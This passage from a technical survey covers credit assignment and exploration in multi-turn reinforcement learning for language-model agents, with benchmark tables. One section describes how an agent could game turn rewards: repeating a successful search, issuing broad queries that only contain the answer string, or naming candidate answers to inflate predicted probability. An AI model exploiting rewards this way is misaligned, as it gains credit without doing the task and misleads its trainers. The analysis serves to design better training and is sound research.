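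The average score is 1/2, so trajectory-level credit gives −1/2 to everything in rollout 3, including the good opening. In the equation above, this −1/2 is the sum of −2/3 for later events, +1/6 for the opening itself and 0 for earlier events. The opening's average credit over the three rollouts in which the agent opens the right file is still +1/6, so the errors cancel.

Grouping by shared state compares only the three rollouts that have the right file open. Their average score is 2/3, so the right edits receive +1/3 each and the wrong edit receives −2/3. No other rollout shares rollout 4's state at the edit, so its edit receives 0. Grouping does not help with the opening, because all four rollouts start in the same state and each opening still receives the final score of its own rollout.

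An accurate critic would predict a score of 1/2 at the start, 2/3 with the right file open and 0 with the wrong one open. A turn's advantage is the change in this prediction over the turn, with the actual score replacing the prediction after the last turn. Opening the right file therefore has an advantage of 1/6, whatever the agent does next.

This correction depends on λ, which is 0 in the critic column, so each turn's advantage depends only on the change over that turn. PPO usually adds later changes as well, with weights λ, λ² and so on. With λ = 0.9, the good opening in rollout 3 receives 1/6 − 0.9 × 2/3, or −0.43, which is close to the −1/2 it receives with λ = 1. In longer episodes, λ = 0.9 is more useful, because a mistake 20 turns later has a weight of only 0.12. Lower values of λ remove more noise from later turns but rely more on the critic.

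### Learned critics

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, were early to train a critic on whole turns. Their method works at two levels. At the upper level, the critic learns two functions from a store of all earlier turns. Its estimate of $Q(h,a)$ moves towards

$$r + \gamma V(h')$$

where $r$ is the turn's reward and $h'$ the next history. Its estimate of $V(h)$ moves towards the average *Q* of new responses that the current policy writes to the same history. At the lower level, the policy writes responses to stored histories, the critic estimates their advantages, and REINFORCE applies each advantage to every token of the response. The lower level does not need the environment, so each real interaction can serve for many updates.

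Zhou and colleagues mainly trained GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters, and used another small language model as the critic. In one of their tasks, Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for every turn without a correct guess. ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 episodes, while token-level PPO needed more than 100,000. A 7-billion-parameter policy learned a version with ten possible words much faster than GPT-2 did.

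PPO discards old episodes and ArCHer reuses them, so the hundredfold difference doesn't measure the value of finer credit. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare ArCHer with GRPO. Their baseline closest to trajectory-level credit imitates every action in the best 10% of recent episodes, and ArCHer outperformed it on all four of the harder tasks, including WebShop. However, ArCHer needs a separate critic, which is too inaccurate to help much at first.

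Turn-PPO, from Li and colleagues, trains on fresh episodes like PPO, but its critic makes one prediction per turn, after the latest observation. It needs the same computation as token-level PPO, including a full critic. In the baseline setup, a batch of 32 rollouts covered 32 tasks with PPO and two with GRPO.

The table gives average rewards, which are not success rates and have different scales in the two environments.

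| Environment | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO didn't crash, Turn-PPO scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. Most of its benefit came from keeping training from crashing, which token-level PPO also did. Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from crashing by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty or using more tasks with fewer rollouts each. At best, these changes delayed the crash. They attribute the crashes to the uniform advantage and the noise in estimates from sampled rollouts, but they didn't change either one on its own.

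Turn-PPO is also sensitive to its settings. The critic's learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stall or diverge. Turn-level training worked well with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, but token-level PPO needed both to be 1, which prevents the critic from keeping later mistakes out of the credit given to early turns.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine credit for turns with credit for tokens. One critic has two outputs, which predict the return before each turn and before each token. The method computes advantages from both, then subtracts the average token advantage within each turn:

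$$A_{t,k} = A^{\text{turn}}_t + \alpha\big(A^{\text{token}}_{t,k} - \overline{A^{\text{token}}_t}\big)$$

Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.3, its three tokens have advantages of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and α = 1. Subtracting the tokens' average of 0.1 from each and adding the turn's 0.3 gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Their average is still 0.3, so the token estimates only redistribute credit within the turn. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 72.8% of tasks with this rule and 55.0% when the trainer added the token advantages without subtracting their average. A critic and policy that used only turn-level credit reached 68.0%.

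Chen and colleagues reduced the critic's computation by building it from only the first 2 of the model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's share of training time from about 26% to 4%, and the policy performed better than with the full critic. A critic may therefore be able to be much smaller than the policy.

They also trained several methods themselves, using a 3-billion-parameter model that receives the puzzle as an image for Sokoban, and a 7-billion-parameter model for ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. The "sparse" version of Sokoban rewards only the outcome, while the "dense" version also gives rewards along the way. GiGPO, explained in the next part, is Feng and colleagues' method of grouping by state.

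| Method | Sokoban, sparse | Sokoban, dense | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Turn-PPO achieves most of VETTA's improvement over GRPO, so assigning credit to each turn separately seems to matter more here than assigning it to each token separately. The differences of a few points between VETTA and Turn-PPO are uncertain because Chen and colleagues repeated the test but not the training.

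### When critics predict poorly

The table also shows that training with a critic can work worse than training without one. Token-level PPO, which uses a critic, solved less than half as many dense Sokoban puzzles as GRPO, which doesn't. PPO also did worse in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4% of tasks with PPO and 72.8% with GRPO.

The ALFWorld result may reflect the implementation more than critics in general. According to Chen and colleagues, that version of PPO copies the episode's score to the end of every turn and computes the advantages within each turn separately, so it uses the critic only as a baseline. In the bug example, the good opening in rollout 3 would again receive about −1/2, because the critic's prediction of 2/3 after it isn't used. Chen and colleagues let advantages pass from one turn to the next and reached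 74.8% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 68.7% for the version in Feng and colleagues' paper.

Errors in the predictions also bring back the noise from routine turns. If $\sigma^2$ measures the variance that they add per turn, Pernot and Retault find that the critic's lead in signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}}$$

If 4 of 100 turns are critical, a perfect critic has a lead of 5, ignoring constants. The lead falls to 3.5 when the critic's error variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.04, and to 1.9 when it is 0.25. A critic can therefore help most in environments with few critical turns, but it also has to be most accurate there.

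This formula covers only errors that average out. A critic that consistently overrates a type of action will push the policy towards it, and collecting more rollouts with the same critic won't help. The risk is greatest when the agent can't try the action and see the result. When Zhou and colleagues trained on a fixed set of Twenty Questions episodes, one version of ArCHer scored −20, the score for never finding the word. Another version, which stayed closer to the recorded actions, scored −14.1, while imitating the episodes scored −16.8.

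### Grouping rollouts by repeated states

Feng and colleagues' GiGPO gets turn-level credit without a critic. Within a GRPO group of eight rollouts, it looks for environment states that occur more than once, such as the same room or web page. For each repeated state, it gathers every action taken there and compares the discounted returns that followed. The final advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{episode}}_i + \omega A^{\text{state}}_{i,t}$$

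with ω = 1. The first term is ordinary trajectory-level credit. In the bug example, the wrong edit in rollout 3 would receive −1/2 − 2/3, or about −1.17, and the good opening −1/2 − 1/2, or −1. GiGPO therefore penalizes the good opening almost as much as the mistake.

When an agent returns to the same page, the credit for each action it takes there depends heavily on discounting. Suppose a shopping agent clicks the wrong item in turn two, goes back in turn three, clicks the right item in turn four and buys it in turn five for a reward of 1. In another rollout, the agent clicks "next page" on the same results page and earns no reward. With γ = 0.95, the returns after the three clicks are 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right item and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The ranking is sensible, but the wrong item still gets a positive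 advantage because the agent recovered from it. Without discounting, the wrong item would get as much credit as the right one.

Finding the groups and computing the extra advantages took 0.54 seconds per training iteration, on top of 363 seconds for everything else. That is about 0.15%. (The paper's figure of less than 0.002% appears to be a slip.)

This works only if states recur. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit. Early in training, many repetitions came from agents going in circles or making invalid moves. By iteration 140, most groups had 6 to 8 members, because the eight rollouts had begun to follow similar routes. If all eight also take the same action in a state, the comparison reflects only what happened afterwards and can't be used to judge that action.

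Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, also counted ALFWorld steps without a match and found 30% to 36%. Their method, ProxMO, replaces exact matches with a weighted average over all rollouts of the task:

$$A^{\text{state}}_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - \sum_j w_{ij} R_{j,t}, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\,\text{sim}(s_{i,t},\, s_{j,t})/0.1}$$

The similarity is 1 for texts with the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common, and rare words count more toward it. A state with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. The method raised training time by 1.09%.

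As written, the sum includes the rollout itself, with a similarity of 1. If the seven other states each have a similarity of 0.5, the rollout's own return makes up about 95% of its baseline and its advantage is close to zero. ProxMO therefore helps with near matches but does little for a state that is unlike the others. It also compares only states with the same turn number, so it can miss a match between two rollouts that reach the same room one turn apart. And two states can be worded similarly but differ in an important way, such as whether a drawer is open or closed.

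ProxMO also strengthens the advantages of successes on hard tasks and weakens those of failures on easy ones. With the published settings, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report that removing the adjustment lowers performance, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain much of the gain.

The next table gives success rates for the three newer methods, each with the GRPO result its paper uses for comparison.

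| Method | Model size | ALFWorld: GRPO → method | WebShop: GRPO → method | Extra cost over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.5 billion | 72.8% → 86.1% | 56.8% → 67.4% | 0.15% more time |
| GiGPO | 7 billion | 77.6% → 90.2% | 66.1% → 75.2% | Not measured |
| ProxMO | 1.5 billion | 70.3% → 90.6% | 52.2% → 67.1% | 1.09% more time |
| ProxMO | 7 billion | 79.8% → 94.5% | 67.2% → 76.5% | Not measured |
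| VETTA | 1.5 billion | 72.8% → 91.9% | 56.8% → 73.8% | A two-layer critic |
| VETTA | 7 billion | 77.6% → 95.5% | 66.1% → 76.0% | A two-layer critic |

All three methods gain at least 9 points over trajectory-level credit. The evidence is not fully independent, because Chen and colleagues took their GRPO figures on these two benchmarks from Feng and colleagues' paper. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the GRPO rates in the previous section's SAPO comparison are also identical to these. With that model, the three methods are within 1.3 points of each other on WebShop, so these results give no clear reason to prefer a critic to grouping.

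### When states never recur

ALFWorld and WebShop are unusually well suited to grouping by repeated state, because they describe rooms and pages in fixed wording and offer a limited set of actions. States are less likely to repeat for a coding agent, whose terminal output contains file paths, times and the effects of its earlier edits, or in conversations with users, which rarely reach the same sentence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that small differences can prevent equivalent states from being matched. If no state recurs, the second term of GiGPO's advantage is zero and the method becomes GRPO.

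This fallback protects GiGPO only when there are no matches, and matches can lower performance as well as raise it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GiGPO beat GRPO by 35 points on sparse Sokoban and by 2 points on ScienceWorld, but lost by 13 points on dense Sokoban.

One possible reason for harm is that the same text can appear in different states. For example, two shopping agents may see the same results page when one has ten turns left and the other has one. Comparing their returns then credits the action with a difference that existed before the action. Zhang therefore recommends restoring the environment and any hidden state of the running program, rather than relying on identical text. In open-ended tasks, trainers who want to try several actions from the same state generally have to save the episode partway through and continue it more than once.

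## Assigning credit with intermediate feedback and replayed episodes

Saving an episode partway through and continuing it several times takes a lot of computing time, so most methods that use more than the final score rely on evidence that is faster to compute. Some check each tool call as it happens. Others estimate how much closer a call brought the agent to the answer, or judge the call afterwards using the known solution. Each method gives every turn a number, which can differ from the turn's real effect on the result.

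### Rewards for single tool calls

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests *turn rewards*, which score a single turn, in a very small environment. The agent receives a trivia question, may search Wikipedia once, and then answers. It gets 0.2 if the search call works and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The outcome reward is at most 1.9, made up of 1.0 for an exact match, 0.5 if the response contains an accepted answer, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

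They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways. One run used only the outcome reward. Another added the two rewards together and gave the whole episode one advantage. A third kept them separate:

$$A_{\text{search}} = A^{\text{turn}} + \lambda A^{\text{outcome}}, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = A^{\text{outcome}}$$

Both terms compare a rollout with others for the same question, as in GRPO. The search gets a share of the credit for the outcome because it affects the answer, but the answer gets no credit for the earlier search.

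| Training | Searches that worked | Results contained the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards merged | 100% | 74% | 33% |
| Rewards separate | 100% | 79% | 50% |

The agent trained only on outcomes stopped searching and ended up worse than the untrained model. Keeping the rewards separate raised exact matches by 17 points compared with merging them. The searches were only slightly better, so most of the gain probably came from the answering turn. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, but half of the searches return the correct answer. With merged rewards, a wrong answer gets an advantage of +1 after a good search and −1 after a poor one, while with separate rewards it gets 0 in both cases. Like other trajectory-level credit, the merged version is right on average but adds a lot of noise.

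### Rewards for progress towards the answer

Checks like these require someone to define a useful result for each tool. When the trainer knows the correct answer, it can instead measure how much easier each turn makes that answer to predict. In *information gain policy optimization* (IGPO), as *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, the trainer computes the probability that the policy assigns to the correct answer given the transcript up to the end of each turn. The change in this probability over a turn is that turn's reward, except that the last turn receives the outcome reward.

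Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a frozen copy of the starting model for this measurement, so the yardstick stays the same while the policy learns. Write $\ell_k$ for the correct answer's average log-probability per token after *k* tool calls. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\ell_k + 0.1$, and the credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Because of the ratio, the same increase in average log-probability earns more when the agent is closer to the answer. An increase from −5.1 to −5.0 earns 0.02, while one from −0.2 to −0.1 earns 0.41.

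These credits *telescope*, meaning that all the gaps except the first and last cancel when the trainer adds the credits up. A search that returns familiar information receives no credit. If one document leads away from the answer and the next leads back, their credits cancel.

However, a search often returns only links, and the answer becomes predictable one turn later, when the agent opens a page. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. When opening a page closes much of the gap, that call gets 41% of the credit, the call before it gets 33%, and the one before that gets 26%. A useless call in either of those earlier positions gets the same share, so the exact cancellation no longer holds.

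Tao and colleagues trained agents on synthetic questions that required evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per episode. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed document collection.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| Grouping by repeated state | 27.7% | 33.0% |
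| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

Grouping by repeated state did worse than plain GRPO, which fits the concern that states rarely recur in open-ended tasks. The larger TRACE model also beat GRPO by 2 to 8 points on three tests that used the open web. Each result comes from a single training run, but TRACE led with both models and on all four tests.

Adding the simplest version of the reward, the raw change in log-probability, raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.0% to 32.4%. This version is close to IGPO's reward. Using the logarithmic ratio instead raised accuracy to 35.5%. Both rewards depend on a short, known answer. A software bug may have many good fixes, so the probability of one particular patch is weak evidence of whether the agent is close to another.

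### How an agent can game a turn reward

Zeng and colleagues limit the agent to one search, which stops it from earning extra reward by repeating a successful query. If they had allowed unlimited searches and added up the rewards, an agent that found the right page could earn 2.1 by running the same query three times, more than the 1.9 available for a perfect answer. The two repeats would give it no new information.

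A single search can also score well without helping the agent, because the check only tests whether the answer's text appears in the results. One of their sample questions asks for the serial killer known as the "Killer Clown". A query for a long list of serial killers could return John Wayne Gacy's name and earn the full 0.7, but the agent would still not know which name to choose.

Designers have tried to discourage repetition. StepSearch, covered in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines rewards for information gain with penalties for redundant searches. Telescoping credits have a similar effect without a separate penalty. But the transcript that TRACE scores includes the agent's own words, so an agent could make the correct answer easier to predict by naming several likely answers in a query before it found any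 evidence.

Failed episodes can also earn substantial turn rewards. *CIGPO* (2026), a variant of IGPO for agents that read evidence, reports the total information gain in 3,972 episodes. The gain averaged 4.06 for correct answers, 2.10 for wrong answers in the right format, and 2.97 for episodes that broke the format rules and so scored zero for accuracy. Easier questions may explain some of the gap between correct and wrong answers.

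A good search may deserve a reward even if the agent then misreads the page and fails the episode. But with turn rewards, the policy can earn more by collecting them than by finishing the task, so TRACE gives the outcome a large weight. When Tao and colleagues made the turn credit too strong, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 31.1%, and when they spread credit over too many later turns, it fell to 28.9%, below plain GRPO.

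### Critics that see the solution

During training, a critic can use information that the agent will never have. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives its turn-level critic information such as the reference solution, while the agent sees only the conversation. On ColBench, a set of collaborative programming and web-design tasks, this raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing methods.

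The earlier example with a key in one of four files shows why the agent can learn from a critic that has information the agent lacks. Suppose the critic's input includes the key's location, file 3. The critic gives a value of 1 to guessing file 3, 0 to guessing any other file, and 1 to calling the tool, because the agent can then read the location and answer correctly. In this episode, a correct guess gets the same value as the tool call. But the agent can't see the location before calling the tool, so over many episodes guessing averages 1/4 and calling the tool averages 1.

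In general, with *z* for the hidden information and *h* for the history,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[Q(h, z, a) \mid h\big] = Q(h, a)$$

as long as the agent chooses its action without seeing *z*. The critic's extra knowledge makes each estimate more precise but doesn't change the average. Imitation lacks this protection, which is why the agents that Su and colleagues trained to copy a better-informed model acted on facts they had never looked up.

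The critic still has to evaluate approaches that differ from the reference solution. If it treats every difference as a mistake, it will penalize valid alternatives, and more episodes will not correct that bias.

### Scoring turns in hindsight

Another way to use the outcome is to ask how much more likely an action looks once one knows that the episode succeeded. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid h)}$$

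If an agent reads the error log first in 20% of all episodes but in 60% of the successful ones, the ratio is 3. Episodes in which it reads the log first therefore succeed three times as often as the average episode from the same history.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate this ratio. The method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and has the model compute the probability of each recorded action given that outcome. This step takes only 8.3% of training time because the model doesn't generate any text. The trainer multiplies the episode's discounted reward by the estimated ratio, compares the result across the group, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

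With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with the 77.6% and 66.1% that Feng and colleagues reported for GRPO. Its WebShop episodes were also shorter, at about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. HCAPO led grouping by repeated state by at most 1 point in this comparison, which is less than the variation between training runs.

HCAPO only roughly approximates the ratio in Bayes' rule, because it divides an action's hindsight score by the average score of all turns in the episode rather than by the action's original probability. Suppose two routine actions score 0.99 each and a crucial one scores 0.60. The average is 0.86, so the routine actions get ratios of 1.15 and the crucial one gets 0.70. If the policy originally chose the crucial action with probability 0.20, its true ratio is 3, and it should have received the most credit.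 Tan and colleagues limit this error by setting negative hindsight terms to zero in successful episodes, so the action at least keeps its GRPO credit.

If failures score 0, HCAPO also can't distinguish good turns from bad ones within a failed episode, because any ratio multiplied by zero is zero. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids the extra pass through the model by estimating the right-hand side of Bayes' rule, which requires only a success probability for each state. It reports that HCAPO's credit step took about 10 seconds, the longest of any method in its comparison.

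### Replaying an episode from a saved state

These scores are all predictions of how much a turn mattered. The trainer can test this more directly by returning to the moment before the turn, trying a different action, letting the agent continue, and comparing the outcomes. The trainer has to repeat both branches several times because later turns involve chance.

A transcript alone doesn't restore the environment to an earlier turn. If an agent edited a file in turn three and the trainer pastes the transcript into a new session, the agent will read that it made the edit, but the new machine will have the original file.

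| What to restore | Examples | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Files, databases, shopping baskets | Earlier actions have no effect in the new branch |
| Running programs and sessions | A test server, an open browser, a login | A command that should work fails |
| Sources of variation | The clock, usage limits, random seeds | The branches differ in their conditions as well as in the action |
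| The model's internal state | Cached calculations, the token sampler | The model gives slightly different probabilities to the same continuation |

The trainer can use the same random seeds in both branches to make the comparison more precise, or draw new seeds for each branch and average over more repetitions. The seeds that produced the original episode must not bias the comparison toward one branch.

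The model's internal state matters even without any tools. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model had been close to choosing something else, Matteson tried the alternative and compared the final answers. Matteson did this three times, twice from the model's saved internal state and once after feeding the text in again. Computers round slightly differently when they group the same calculations in another way, and these differences can change the next token.

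In the main experiment, feeding in the text changed the sign of the estimated credit, or moved it to or from zero, in 33.8% of cases. Repeating the test from the saved state did so in 15.1%. Across six setups, the gap between these two rates was 14 to 28 percentage points. It disappeared when Matteson used software that always rounds the same way. Most of the changes were between zero and a nonzero value, and they didn't favor either direction, so averages over many tokens remain usable. A method that picks out a few "critical" tokens is much less reliable, because it depends on the individual estimates.

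Zhang recommends that anyone who uses replay repeat identical branches and report how much the results differ. An apparent effect smaller than this difference may be noise.

Precise replay also requires many continuations. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, the trainer needs about 48 continuations of each before the difference is twice its standard error. Testing every turn of a 50-turn episode against one alternative would take 4,800 continuations. Replay is therefore easier to use for checking a sample of turns than as the main source of credit.

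### What a restored state can show

Zhang's survey, which appeared in April 2026 and which he revised in August, includes two propositions about when such comparisons are valid. He defines the effect of an action *a* relative to an alternative *a′* as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid z\big]$$

where *z* is the complete state before the action and $\tau^{a}$ is an episode that continues after *a*. According to the first proposition, the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of this effect. The trainer has to restore the same state for both branches and be able to carry out both actions. The branches also have to share the same policy afterwards, the same turn limit, the same scoring, and the same rule for random events.

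The measured effect of an action depends on these choices. In the earlier bug example, the agent succeeded 2/3 of the time after opening the right file and never after opening the wrong one. Opening the right file therefore has an effect of 2/3 compared with opening the wrong file, but 1/6 compared with the policy's usual mix of actions. Both effects would be smaller if the policy could recover from opening the wrong file.

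### The hidden coin

Zhang's second proposition is that text logs may not even be enough to determine whether an action helps or hurts if the trainer can't restore the state and has no other grounds for a fair comparison. In his proof, a hidden coin determines the action, the text before the action is always the same, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose the coin is a server's warning light, which is on half the time. Human operators restart the server when the light is on and wait when it is off. Every repair succeeds. The log records the actions and scores but not the light, so it contains equal numbers of restarts and waits, all with a score of 1. The following two worlds would both produce this log.

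| Light | Action in the log | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarting scores 1 | Waiting would score 0 | Waiting would score 1 |
| Off | Waiting scores 1 | Restarting would score 1 | Restarting would score 0 |

In world A, restarting is better than waiting by 1 when the light is on and makes no difference when it is off, so its average effect compared with waiting is +1/2. In world B, restarting makes no difference when the light is on and is worse by 1 when it is off, so its average effect is −1/2. A method that compares the logged scores will find no difference between the actions in either world. A larger log or a better critic can't help, because both worlds produce the same logs. A trainer who could set the light and try both actions with it on and with it off would need four repairs to find out which world it is.

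This doesn't undermine ordinary policy-gradient training. The operators' choices depended on a light that was missing from the log, whereas a language-model agent chooses based only on its context. If the trainer saves that exact context, the environment's hidden state can influence the choice only through what was saved. The model's random sampling then works like random assignment in a medical trial, provided the policy sometimes takes each action. Zhang allows for this case. Trajectory-level credit can therefore be right on average without restoring anything.

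The same problem arises when a trainer learns from human demonstrations, from logs that omit part of what the agent saw, or from the pooled records of several policies that acted under different conditions. It also affects explanations of single episodes. A language model that reads a transcript and picks out the decisive turn is predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently there, and Zhang treats such judgments as proxies until someone compares them with real continuations.

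### How many methods address these problems

Zhang also examined 42 papers on credit assignment, 15 of them on single-response reasoning and the rest on agents or mixed settings. He counted how many proposed a method that responds to each problem:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| Weak checks on single steps | 32 of 42 |
| Limited replay | 19 of 42 |
| Hidden state | 10 of 42 |

Most of the effort has thus gone into scoring steps that are hard to check, and much less into the hidden state that can make those scores misleading. A paper counts if its method responds to the problem, even if it doesn't solve it. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and the two researchers who independently classified them disagreed on hidden state in nine cases, so the exact figure of 10 is uncertain.

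Only 10 of the 42 papers repeated the training to measure how much results vary between runs. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) adds that researchers still evaluate multi-turn methods mainly by whether whole episodes succeed. A higher success rate shows that a method helped training, but the method can still give many individual turns the wrong credit, as HCAPO's treatment of crucial actions suggests.

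## Getting the agent to explore

Credit assignment can only divide credit among actions the agent took. If none of its attempts works, training depends on the agent trying something else. Getting it to do so is an old problem in reinforcement learning, called *exploration*.

A simulated robot usually starts with random movements and has to discover which ones are useful. A pretrained language model starts with mostly sensible attempts, such as reading the code before fixing a bug, but it rarely samples anything else. If the right command has a probability of one in a million, no realistic number of rollouts will include it. Older exploration methods often count visits to each state. This works on a grid of 36 squares, but an agent with a browser and a terminal can reach too many pages, files and command outputs to list, and most of them have nothing to do with its task.

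### When every rollout fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout scores 0. If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* rollouts in a group score 0 with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 without a success | Groups of 64 without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1%, only about one in 13 groups of eight rollouts contains a success the agent can learn from. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Every Rollout Fails* that one model averaged 83.7 turns per rollout on software tasks, so 13 groups would take about 8,700 turns. Even the useful group is weak evidence because, as Su and colleagues point out, its gradient depends on the one or two rollouts that happened to succeed.

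Larger groups help when success is rare, but not when the model practically never samples the right actions. In one experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), the agent had to enter a three-color passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model succeeded 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, even groups of 256 rollouts contained no success, and the agent never improved. Trying the codes systematically would have easily found the right one, since even six colors allow only 216 codes. But GRPO's rollouts are independent, so the agent can make the same wrong guess hundreds of times.

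*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found a similar limit on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks. GRPO produced no measurable gain on tasks that the agent had already mastered. The same recipe raised success from 20% to 42% on ten tasks where random sampling already succeeded more often than always choosing the likeliest token. GRPO thus needs successes that are possible but not yet routine. (Whether it can also add new abilities is a separate question.)

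### How training narrows behavior

An update makes rewarded actions more likely and their alternatives less likely, and the task reward gives the agent no incentive to keep a second method. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of alternatives by comparing Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If Pass@1 rises while Pass@8 falls, the agent has become more reliable on fewer problems, which they call *exploration collapse*.

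The table shows success rates before and after 1,000 steps of PPO on Sokoban and Frozen Lake.

| Model | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | Frozen Lake, Pass@1 | Frozen Lake, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 5.5% → 16.9% | 25.8% → 35.9% | 8.1% → 22.8% | 32.8% → 30.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.3% → 21.2% | 33.2% → 39.8% | 10.2% → 10.8% | 41.0% → 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 16.3% → 25.6% | 47.3% → 34.0% | 17.2% → 22.1% | 49.2% → 30.7% |
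| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 12.5% → 31.4% | 35.9% → 35.5% | 6.9% → 7.6% | 26.9% → 16.0% |

The clearest Sokoban case is the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, it could solve 47% of the puzzles within eight attempts (Pass@8), and roughly a third of its attempts at those puzzles succeeded. After training, it could solve only 34% of the puzzles, but about three quarters of its attempts at those succeeded. But the pattern is less consistent than the paper's text suggests. Pass@8 fell for all four models on Frozen Lake, while on Sokoban it rose for two and barely changed for a third. Each figure comes from a single training run.

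On ALFWorld and WebShop, by contrast, both measures rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the text is to the model. Their Sokoban boards are rows of symbols, which the small Qwen model predicted far worse than random guessing among the seven possible symbols would. ALFWorld and WebShop use ordinary English. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways too. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good.

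A more direct test is to ask agents to explore and see how much they find. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 steps in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or the crafting game TextCraft, with no task except to learn about their surroundings. Agents were scored on how much they discovered from a prepared list of places, objects and other facts. GRPO training on ordinary tasks reduced the average score from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger commercial model, scored 89.5%.

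Part of the decline came from the trained model stopping early. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model explored for an average of 37 to 63 steps, depending on the game, and the trained one for only 7 to 12. Task training rewards finishing, so this may reflect a habit of finishing quickly more than an inability to explore.

Agents can also get stuck without any change to their weights. *APEX* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents built on Gemini 3 Flash in a 5 × 5 maze for 20 episodes of 10 steps. One agent used Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on each episode and reads them in the next. It found a route to a reward of 40 and kept repeating it, and never found the reward of 80 elsewhere in the maze. An agent without memory earned less on average but occasionally reached the 80. In most results from three text adventure games, Reflexion also had a higher average score but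 a lower maximum. The notes caused this narrowing, so the result isn't direct evidence about policy gradients, but it does show that an agent's average reward can rise while it misses a larger reward.

### Bonuses for variety and novelty

The usual first remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a term to the objective for keeping the model's choices spread out:

$$J(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

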